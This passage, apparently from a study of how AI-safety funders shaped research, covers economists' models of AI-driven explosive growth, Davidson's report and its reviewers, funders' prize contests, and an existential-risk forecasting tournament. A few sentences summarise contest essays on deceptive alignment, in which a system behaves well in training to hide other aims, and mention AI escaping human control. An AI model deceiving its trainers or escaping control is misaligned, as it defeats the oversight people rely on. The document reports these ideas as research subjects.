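Effects on legislation are harder to establish. In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires federal agencies to assess existential risk, a concept that came from philosophers, and defines it in terms of human extinction. Martínez and Winter studied how ordinary people understand the phrase, hoping to help lawmakers who use it. Bliss says the advocates he studied took a leading role in many such legal and policy efforts, but confidentiality prevented him from describing most of them, so readers cannot check the claim against a particular clause. LawAI also says its work "significantly shaped" how the EU is implementing its AI rules, but does not name a provision. Weil regularly advises legislators, but in 2024 Bliss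 still listed liability and insurance schemes for AI companies as proposals rather than laws.

The clearest change is in how the lawyers describe their purpose. In 2022 the project aimed to reduce existential risk and help future generations flourish. LawAI's stated mission is to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law". The legal profession's values may have gradually replaced those of effective altruism, or the institute may simply have learned to address a wider audience. One of Bliss's interviewees had found that policymakers disliked the way effective altruists talk, and said "you need to speak a different dialect with them."

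## Economists asked whether AI could make growth explode

Economists had an easier start than the lawyers who founded the Legal Priorities Project, who had to persuade donors that law could help with AI risk. Open Philanthropy measured transformative AI against the Industrial Revolution, so its main concern was already partly about economic growth. Before Open Philanthropy consulted them, several economists had also asked whether AI could make growth explode. Some of them later reviewed Open Philanthropy's own research, so it is hard to separate their independent interest from commissioned work.

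### Nordhaus and the Toronto conference

Nordhaus (2015), *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, tested the idea that progress in computing and AI will cross a boundary, the singularity, after which improvements come ever faster and growth accelerates sharply. In his model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs to production. He concluded from several tests that the singularity was not near. For example, according to a forum post summarising the tests, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it was slowing down. The share of income going to the owners of capital should also climb towards 100%.

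Nordhaus needed no invitation from an AI safety funder, and published his paper a year before Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority. By then, people outside mainstream economics had been discussing the question for fifty years. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, the novelist Vernor Vinge in 1993 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy with machines that can do all human work, and in 2013 Anders Sandberg, of Bostrom's institute in Oxford, reviewed the existing models of a singularity.

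Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. Machines took over one task after another in that time, yet growth in the United States was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. They explained this with an observation William Baumol made in 1967. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Spending shifts to goods and services that are still slow and expensive to produce, and these limit the growth of the whole economy. In their model, machines can take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, getting ever closer to doing everything, while the economy grows at a constant rate.

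The 2017 working paper names no funder. The version of the published chapter on Charles Jones's Stanford website refers readers to a separate page for the sources of research support. The three economists wrote the paper for a conference in Toronto in September 2017. The book containing the final version, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2020), lists the conference's supporters as the Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a University of Toronto programme and an initiative of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The organisers complained that economists had done little research on AI, and wanted to set an agenda for those who would.

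The paper received no AI safety money, as far as its credits show, but other funders had encouraged economists to write about AI. It has a small link to the Future of Life Institute, because Aghion and his co-authors thank Michael Webb, the only economist to lead one of the institute's 2015 projects.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted an answer

By 2021 Open Philanthropy was using a forecast from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, a member of its staff. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20% to 30% a year, and put the chance of it arriving at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. If economists had strong reasons to expect that rate to continue until 2100, Cotra's forecast had to be wrong.

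Karnofsky prompted an investigation by Tom Davidson, who worked for Open Philanthropy and had a master's degree in physics and philosophy, according to Lawfare's *Tom Davidson*. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy every two or three years. A shorter account for general readers, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), explained that the larger AI's effects were likely to be and the sooner they would come, the stronger the case for the funder to prioritize work on AI's risks.

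Davidson began with two conflicting trends. Income per person in the richest countries had grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, which suggests that it will keep growing at about that rate. Over 10,000 years, however, growth in world output had sped up. The annual rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Davidson's colleague David Roodman had fitted a curve to this longer history. Taken literally, the curve implies that world output will become infinite by 2047.

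Davidson gave both trends some weight and looked for a mechanism that could explain them. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods allowed more people to survive, and those people had more ideas. Around 1880, families in rich countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier. New ideas still made people richer but no longer led to larger populations, and growth levelled off. Davidson argued that if AI systems could do research as well as people, the wealth from new ideas would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could accelerate again.

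He put the chance of AI causing explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He got this by multiplying a chance of over 30% that human-level AI would arrive early enough by a chance of over a third that explosive growth would follow. He also gave at least a 25% chance to a slowdown that would leave the world economy doubling only about every 50 years by 2100. He was considerably more cautious than Cotra, but his estimates were high enough for the funder to keep taking explosive growth seriously.

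### When do ideas feed on themselves?

Two of Davidson's reviewers, Philip Trammell of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, have set out the mechanism more formally. Their *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) surveys economists' models of an economy in which AI can do nearly all work. They credit fellowships at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the Brookings Institution, and support from Korinek's business school. They list no AI safety funder in their acknowledgements, though they don't identify those institutions' donors.

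The standard model starts with a stock of ideas, A, and an amount of research effort, S, such as the number of researchers. New ideas arrive at the rate

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^φ

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes the effect of adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes the effect of past discoveries. It is positive if they make the next discovery easier, and negative if researchers have already found the easy ideas.

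If AI takes over research but people still do other work, output is roughly proportional to A. If a fixed share of output pays for research machines, S is also proportional to A. New ideas then arrive at a rate proportional to A^(λ+φ), and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). Growth accelerates only if λ + φ is greater than 1.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that implies a φ of about −2 if λ is 1. The sum φ + λ is then −1, well below the threshold. Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 2% a year when AI takes over research. When the stock has doubled, so has research effort, but each unit of effort yields only a quarter as many ideas. New ideas therefore arrive half as fast as before and add to a stock twice as large, so growth has fallen to 0.5% a year. The first doubling takes 75 years and the second 300. In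 this case, ideas alone do not make growth explode, even though machines do all the research.

The result depends heavily on the industry. Trammell and Korinek discuss several estimates, which give these sums if λ is 1:

| Research in | λ + φ | Would growth accelerate? |
|---|---|---|
| The economy as a whole | −1 | No |
| The economy, allowing for a fall in researchers' average ability | About 0.3 | No |
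| Semiconductors | About 1.8 | Yes |
| AI software | Above 1 | Yes |

The second estimate is relevant because an AI company could run many copies of its best model, while a human profession has to hire less able researchers as it grows. The semiconductor estimate assumes that the industry gained nothing from discoveries elsewhere. The software estimate comes from a 2025 review by Daniel Eth and Davidson. They found that the computing power needed for many AI capabilities had fallen by about half each year, and that the number of AI researchers had grown a little more slowly than efficiency had improved. But software improvements may also require data from the wider economy, in which case they would slow if the rest of the economy did not keep up.

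Growth could surge temporarily even if λ + φ is below 1. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the total capacity of Nvidia's chips had doubled about every ten months for six years.

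If AI takes over production as well as research, machines can build more machines without needing more workers. Suppose each machine's yearly output is worth half its cost, the owners reinvest 40% of output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The number of machines grows by 15% a year (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05), even without new ideas. If new ideas double each machine's output, the growth rate rises to 35%.

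Growth accelerates in this economy even when φ is −2. Research effort now increases with the number of machines, which keep multiplying whether or not researchers find anything. With these exponents, ideas tend to grow about a third as fast as machines, or 5% a year at the start, and each improvement makes the machines multiply faster. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider automating production a more reliable route to explosive growth than automating research. Research matters partly because it could help machines do everything else sooner.

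Scarce natural resources might prevent growth from accelerating forever. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which land and other resources earn a constant 5% of income. Growth is then steady. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows by 20% a year, compared with about 1.5% when labour is still essential. Wages could rise or fall, while workers' share of income would shrink towards zero. Trammell and Korinek do not estimate the probability of these outcomes.

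### What Davidson's reviewers disputed

Davidson sought comments from both sides of the argument. He thanks outside economists including Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, whose 2017 paper had emphasised the limits to growth. He does not mention any payment in his acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy published several of the reviews.

Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely". He declined to give a probability, so it is hard to know how far he was from Davidson's 10%. Jones first objected to the argument that growth had risen tenfold before and might do so again. If growth in the distant past was 0.03% instead of 0.3%, it has risen a hundredfold, and by the same reasoning might reach 300%. He thought history showed only that growth could rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument, but pointed out that an economist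 in 1600 could have used the same objection to wrongly dismiss 3% growth.

Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer with one combine harvester harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Such machines have made food so cheap that farming, once about half of American output, is now a couple of percent. AI might do the same to medicine or law while travel, repairs and restaurant meals improved slowly. More self-driving cars would not get anyone across town much faster, and could make traffic worse. Research has bottlenecks too. An AI system that needed a larger particle collider to test a theory would have to wait for someone to build it.

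He and Davidson then disagreed about how much AI could achieve before the bottlenecks limited growth. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson thought output would quadruple. Much of the difference lies in how easily one kind of output can make up for a shortage of another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

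An economy with two equally important halves, producing amounts x and y, shows how Davidson's figure arises. With his elasticity of two-thirds, total output is (½x^−½ + ½y^−½)^−2, which is 1 when both halves produce 1. If x becomes infinite, the first term vanishes and output rises to 4. Jones's figure, a gain of half, would require an elasticity of about 0.37 in the same formula. At 30% growth, an economy quadruples in a little over five years and grows by half in about 18 months, so even on Davidson's figure, explosive growth would be brief unless AI then raised output in the other half too. He thought it might, by controlling robots or inventing treatments that extend life.

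Davidson also suggested that world output could rise a hundredfold if everyone lived as well as people who now consume $1 million a year. Jones replied that this was a different question. Most countries are far behind the richest because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and Davidson had not explained how AI would solve those problems. But Jones found 30% growth more plausible if it lasted only about a decade.

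Another reviewer focused on demand. He thought the chance of explosive output growth was close to zero even if AI could replace people at every task, but put the chance of explosive productivity growth at perhaps 20%. People whose wages doubled every few years might retire at 35 or work 15 hours a week. They would soon have all the refrigerators they wanted, and might spend the rest of their money on handmade suits that are valuable because they take a long time to make. He made an exception for health, since people may always want to live longer.

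The same reviewer complained that Davidson seemed to treat acceleration as the normal expectation. The reviewer wrote that his own daughter had tripled in weight in her first year, and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson said he had not intended to give that impression and changed the report's abstract. A third, more sympathetic reviewer thought explosive growth was conceivable for a few decades. Davidson later acknowledged that two reviewers thought explosive growth much less likely than he did, but said he still disagreed with them.

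### Sceptics who were not asked

The economists Davidson consulted were typical in their scepticism. In a survey he cites of experts on long-run growth, every respondent thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their average forecast was 2.1%. Davidson gave the survey somewhat less weight because it provided data only for the twentieth century and did not ask about AI or outcomes respondents considered less than 10% likely. The respondents rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Their answers are reasonable evidence of what economists expect by default, but weaker evidence of what they would expect after considering machines that can do all human work.

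Recent sceptics have considered AI directly. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) argues from history. Earlier inventions also spread throughout the economy, and many helped researchers as well as factory workers, but none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the United States. It may have taken an extraordinary series of inventions over 150 years just to keep growth at 2%.

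This is good evidence against expecting rapid growth from any technology that still needs human workers. It is weaker evidence about AI that could replace them entirely, since no earlier invention did that. The forecast for the next decade or two is also compatible with Davidson's, which ran to 2100.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, one of the best-known sceptics, has studied AI's effects on the production of goods and services. Trammell and Korinek say his work, like many other analyses, leaves out AI's effects on research. They suggest economists have focused on production partly because they understand it better, and partly because machines have historically replaced low-skilled workers more than researchers. Acemoglu's approach suits a forecast based on the tasks AI can currently do, but it omits the loop that most concerned Davidson and Cotra.

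Think tanks have also criticised the claim. *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, objects that 30% growth would require massive increases in the consumption of food, energy and housing. Davidson had a partial answer: output also rises when products get better, even if no more of them are made. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls Davidson's report and a later one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu "useful as thought experiments but limited methodologically". Open Philanthropy had supported Erdil and Besiroglu's work.

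By 2026 it was normal for economists to ask whether AI could make growth explode. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) asks what would happen if machines could perform every task more cheaply than people. He says AI may be just the latest in a long line of widely useful technologies, but thinks there is a case that this time is different. In September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and co-authors, found that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves.

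### Who influenced whom

Open Philanthropy borrowed economists' work at least as much as it gave them a new subject. The question was in print before the funder approached its reviewers, which would normally support the agenda-first account, but economists had written much of that earlier work. Davidson built his report largely on their growth models, then asked some of them whether he had used the models properly.

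Open Philanthropy asked a narrower question. Nordhaus and Aghion's group had asked whether, and under what conditions, AI could change the growth rate. Davidson asked whether growth would exceed 30% by 2100, a threshold close to the one in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. At least one reviewer answered prepared questions, including how likely he thought explosive growth would be if AI could replace people at every task. That question was about the funder's forecast, and few economists would have framed it that way themselves.

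Judging by the 2015 and 2017 papers, several of the economists would probably have done the work without the funder. Korinek had also published on AI with Joseph Stiglitz before he reviewed Davidson's report. It is less clear whether those who entered the subject through the funder's reports or with its money, such as Erdil and Besiroglu, would have done so otherwise. The two groups came to read and correct each other's work. Charles Jones's copy of the 2017 paper thanks Trammell for finding errors in it.

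There is only modest evidence that the reviews influenced Davidson's work. The reviewers persuaded him to change his abstract and rely less on one historical argument, but not to abandon his conclusion. Korinek's review may have had a more lasting effect. Korinek raised the possibility that AI systems and robots would themselves consume much of what the economy produced, so output could grow explosively while people's own consumption grew much more slowly. Davidson told Jones that he wanted to draw out this distinction in future work.

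## Prizes and forecasting tournaments meant to challenge the funder

Open Philanthropy chose the economists who reviewed Davidson's report, and could guess which of them would disagree with him. A funder has less control over a public prize, because anyone can enter. In September 2022 the Future Fund, which Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed, offered up to $1.5 million to people who could change its mind about AI. The fund collapsed within two months, and Open Philanthropy then ran a smaller contest on almost the same questions. It also gave a prize to a forecasting tournament it had not commissioned, and called the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

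### The Future Fund's offer

In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, who worked for the fund, published three personal probability estimates and invited people to argue for changing them. He defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Estimate | Lower prize threshold | Upper prize threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will lose control of it and die out or lose most of its potential | 15% | 7% | 35% |
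| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

An analysis that moved one of the estimates to a threshold would earn $500,000, and a larger change would earn more. Beckstead said the answers affected how the fund would allocate hundreds of millions of dollars. He also hoped to test the common complaint that speculation about future AI is full of errors that experts could easily point out if they took the trouble.

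The fund would judge the entries itself. Beckstead acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake, so he planned a second panel to look for good entries that the fund had passed over. The company Good Judgment would fill this panel with superforecasters, people with excellent records in short-range forecasting tournaments.

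Readers soon noticed that the main prizes depended on the three probabilities, so no one could win by proving that the fund was concentrating on entirely the wrong aspects of AI, even though Beckstead had written that it might be. The rules also excluded arguments that some other cause mattered more than AI, or that making AI safe would cost ten times as much as the fund supposed. Beckstead replied that the fund wanted to begin with something it could judge fairly cleanly. That was sensible for a first attempt, but it gave outsiders no way to change which questions the fund asked.

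Another reader worried that if nobody won, the fund might take the failure of a $1.5 million offer as strong evidence that it was right. Entrants did not know exactly why Beckstead believed what he did, so they might attack arguments he didn't hold. FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended. The fund's staff resigned in November 2022, a month before the deadline, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

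### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2022) quickly promised a contest of its own, partly so that people who had already worked on entries would not have wasted their time. When it published the rules the following March, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in total, less than half of what the Future Fund would have paid for a single entry that changed its mind enough. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 1 January 2043 or the probability of an existential catastrophe through loss of control if AGI arrived by 2070. Both questions were only slightly changed from ones the Future Fund had asked before its bankruptcy.

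All the judges were Open Philanthropy employees. The organisers kept their names secret so that entrants would not tailor their entries to one person's beliefs. Two-thirds of the marks were for raising considerations that changed a judge's beliefs, and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved.

The judges disagreed widely before they read any essays. Their estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, which were also the two thresholds at which the Future Fund would have paid out. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranged from about 5% to about 50%. An essay could therefore have moved the most worried judge further than the Future Fund had required for a $500,000 prize, and only brought that judge to a view a colleague already held. This range counts against the idea that Open Philanthropy employed only people who were sure of disaster, but it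 also made it hard for any essay to challenge the organisation as a whole.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, September 2023) reported 135 submissions and six winners. The prize money averaged less than $1,700 per entry, which is not much for a long essay. Many entrants probably wanted to write about the subject anyway, had started when the Future Fund was offering far more, or overestimated their chances.

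Most winners argued for less concern. Quintin Pope, who won one of the two first prizes, denied that human evolution is evidence for a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly improve and its good behaviour fails to keep up. David Wheaton put the default chance of "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves well in training to hide other aims, at under 1%. Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people would probably not cause an existential catastrophe. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk from the record of comparable events, and Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each step of an argument affects the final forecast.

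Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse everything in these essays and had sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. Some readers still took the results to mean that Open Philanthropy had become less worried, and one was upset that this had happened just as the danger seemed most urgent. The contest's organiser replied that he wouldn't interpret the entries as having collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, who had been looking for the best challenges to their own views. Readers also asked which arguments had changed which judges' minds. An answer would have been useful, since most of the marks were for changing judges' minds.

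### What interest rates imply about AI

The other first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which uses interest rates to work out what investors expect from AI. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all public information.

Their argument begins with the reasons people save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to put money aside now, and someone who expects to be dead has none. If enough people held either belief, they would save less and borrowers would have to pay more for loans. Economists express this in the Ramsey rule:

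r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is the growth rate. ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to keep their consumption steady over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the real interest rate will be 3% when everyone is certain that the economy will grow by 2% a year, and 31% when everyone is certain that it will grow by 30%, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

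Fear of extinction raises interest rates through ρ. Suppose you think humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year, and you expect your income to stay the same if it survives. If you borrow $10 for a year at no interest, you expect to repay only $5 on average, because you may not be alive to repay. The loan is worth taking at any interest rate below 100%.

Actual rates were far below these levels. The real interest rate on 30-year American government debt ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond with a real rate of −2.4%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in the countries studied by Chow and colleagues. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or investors were making an enormous mistake.

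Since nobody can be certain about AI, they also calculated the 30-year rate that various forecasts would imply. They assumed that AI would raise growth to 30% with a probability of 85% and cause extinction with a probability of 15%, the Future Fund's estimate. Without transformative AI, their model gives a real rate of 2.8%. Different forecasts add the following amounts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
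|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 (the Future Fund's estimate) | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

These figures are much smaller than the jump from 3% to 31% because a bond is most valuable in futures where money is scarce. For example, suppose there is an even chance that the economy will grow by either 30% or 1.8% a year for the next 30 years. With 30% growth, people end up more than 2,000 times richer, so a bond payment hardly matters to them. Investors therefore price the bond almost entirely for the case of slow growth, allowing for a 50% chance that the payment will be almost useless. On the same assumptions about people's preferences, the 30-year rate would rise by only about 2.4 percentage points. A payment is also useless if humanity is extinct, so whether AI is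 safe makes little difference to the rate in the model. Raising the chance of disaster from zero to 100% changes the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

The results are strong evidence that investors in early 2023 did not expect transformative AI within five or ten years. They are much weaker evidence about the Future Fund's forecast. The model's rate without AI is 1.2 points above the actual rate, and this error is slightly larger than the 1.1 points that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would add. The 30-year rate also rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' policies. A one-point change caused by AI would be very hard to detect among such movements.

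Critics mostly attacked the assumption that investors would correct the price. The Effective Altruism Forum reply *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that nobody can expect to get rich by betting on the early arrival of transformative AI, because the bet ties up the investor's money until the investor is either dead or so wealthy that the winnings don't matter. A shrewd investor would instead spend more now, but there is a limit to how much one person can spend.

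Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. An investor who bet against bonds could profit as soon as other investors began to expect AI, because interest rates would rise and bond prices would fall. The investor could then enjoy the profit for years. A three-percentage-point rise in rates would cut the value of one fund of long-dated American bonds by about 60%. The bet would fail if AI killed everyone before markets reacted, but even then it would make sense to borrow money to spend now.

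This reply shows that a profit is possible, but not that enough people are looking for it. A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, remarked that no analyst is paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can spend their savings sooner. Someone who was right about 2043 might also have to hold a losing bet for a decade or more. Other readers thought it already obvious that investors did not expect AGI, because financial analysts hardly mentioned it. If so, low interest rates may reflect investors' inattention more than a considered forecast about AI.

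Chow and colleagues brought a method from economics to the contest and took most of their numbers from people in the field. The 30% growth rate came from Davidson, the main forecast from Cotra, and the risk of disaster and the 2043 benchmark from the Future Fund. The group was already in touch with people in the field, and thanked Philip Trammell and Tamay Besiroglu among others for discussions or comments. In November 2022, under Open Philanthropy's first notice, Halperin seconded a question about whether work published since September would be eligible, so at least one of them had a prize in mind before they published in January. But by November 2023 they had turned the essay into an academic paper with new evidence, which suggests that the money was not their only reason for writing it.

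### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in June 2022, before either prize. Philip Tetlock, whom Irving and Askell had consulted about judges for AI debate, ran it with colleagues at what became the Forecasting Research Institute. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, biology, nuclear war, climate or existential risk in general.

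The tournament took four months. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members of the combined groups argued with each other and forecast again.

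Forecasters usually have a reason to be accurate because events will show whether they were right. But nobody can score a forecast about human extinction by 2100 in time to pay the winners, and nobody would be alive to be paid for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, both of which they could measure sooner.

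The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the experts' final median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 6%, while the superforecasters' was 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the medians were 20% and 9%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction.

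Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the original hope that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce agreement. If two people who respect each other's judgement forecast 6% and 1%, each has some reason to move towards the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when events could not soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

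Some participants had simpler explanations for why the gap hadn't narrowed. They had argued in written comments with about a dozen people, most of them identified only by anonymous usernames. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls to discuss the disagreements properly. These complaints leave open whether better discussion would have narrowed the gap.

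The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that, according to the full report, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. Experts who dismiss the idea of AI extinction are unlikely to spend four months debating it. The experts' median probably overstates their professions' concern, and a funder's recruits may overstate it for the same reason.

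Superforecasters were not representative of all skilled forecasters either. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, was more worried about AI than the average superforecaster. Readers discussing *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the team's estimates were very different, and guessed that its members knew more about the technology and had spent longer thinking about it.

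### Who paid for the tournament, and when

Open Philanthropy provided no money specifically for the tournament, according to Schukraft. In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended and before the institute published the results, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute for future research, worth $6.3 million over three years. In September 2023 it awarded the published report a $75,000 prize.

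Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that their essay contest had given its "top prize" to the institute. This is slightly inaccurate, because although the $75,000 was more than either first prize, Schukraft had announced it as an award outside the contest. The work that Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views was therefore not a response to its call for essays. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for recognising good criticism, but a funder takes less risk by rewarding a finished report than by paying for criticism in advance.

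Tetlock's team had nevertheless used some of the funder's questions. Participants forecast several inputs to Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive, and the institute later compared their answers with hers. The early grants are also hard to interpret. Open Philanthropy may have wanted an independent check on its beliefs whatever the results, or its staff may already have had a good idea of the results. Either way, $6.3 million is 84 times the value of the prize and probably did far more to determine what the institute studied next.

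### How the forecasts have fared

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters by more than the other group. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome. The first three outcomes are scores on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

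| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this result does not show that the experts were also right to worry more about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Someone who expected every technology to improve quickly would have done well on the AI questions but badly on hydrogen.

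The institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100, so neither side can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with it. Individual forecasters of either kind found it hard to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend.

The institute had meanwhile tried to find out why the two sides disagree. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together on the question that divides them. The "concerned" participants, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute had chosen people who disagreed, so these figures do not represent the views of experts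 or superforecasters in general.

The tournament had already shown that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators but disagreed greatly about extinction, so different expectations for the next few years could not explain their disagreement. Some of it was about whether to reason from the details of how AI might escape control or from how rarely anything has come close to wiping out humanity. News about the next AI model may do little to settle that question.

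The tournament's next batch of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about extinction from those who forecast badly. In 2025 it was preparing a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly, which could show sooner whether they change their minds as the technology improves.

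The forecasters' underestimates of AI progress help explain why the contest and the tournament had so little visible effect on the funder. By 2025 Berger and Oehlsen thought some of Open Philanthropy's early views on AI progress, which had once felt radical, seemed "accurate or even conservative in retrospect". They still concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Open Philanthropy had moved away from its prize-winning sceptics on the timing of AI, most likely because of the pace of AI development. Neither the test scores nor the Olympiad medal shows who was right about the danger.

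### Do prizes spread the funder's assumptions?

Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors are more suspicious of prizes and forecasts. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), they argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the summary of a talk Ahmed gave on the research at Princeton's centre for information technology policy, prizes and forecasting reinforce the community's other activities, such as careers advice, and members carry the resulting ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

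They published the article in the journal First Monday, in a special issue on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors similarly complained that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limited what researchers in mainstream computer science could publish.

According to this argument, a contest for critics also recruits them. To compete for Open Philanthropy's money, a critic had to accept that AGI was a meaningful idea, that its arrival date was worth estimating, and that loss of control was the danger to discuss. The organisers strongly encouraged entrants to post their essays on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, another forum popular in AI safety. A labour economist who thought AI's main danger was low wages, or a civil rights lawyer worried about biased policing software, would have had no relevant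 essay to enter.

The tournament has some of the same features. Its question about AGI by 2030 makes Bostrom, one of the field's founders, the judge of whether the field's central prediction has come true. The institute also found that when it asked the public to estimate the risk of extinction in odds, such as one in 10,000, the estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. An institute staff member thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected by the format, because experts had already formed their views and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but the institute had not tested this on them.

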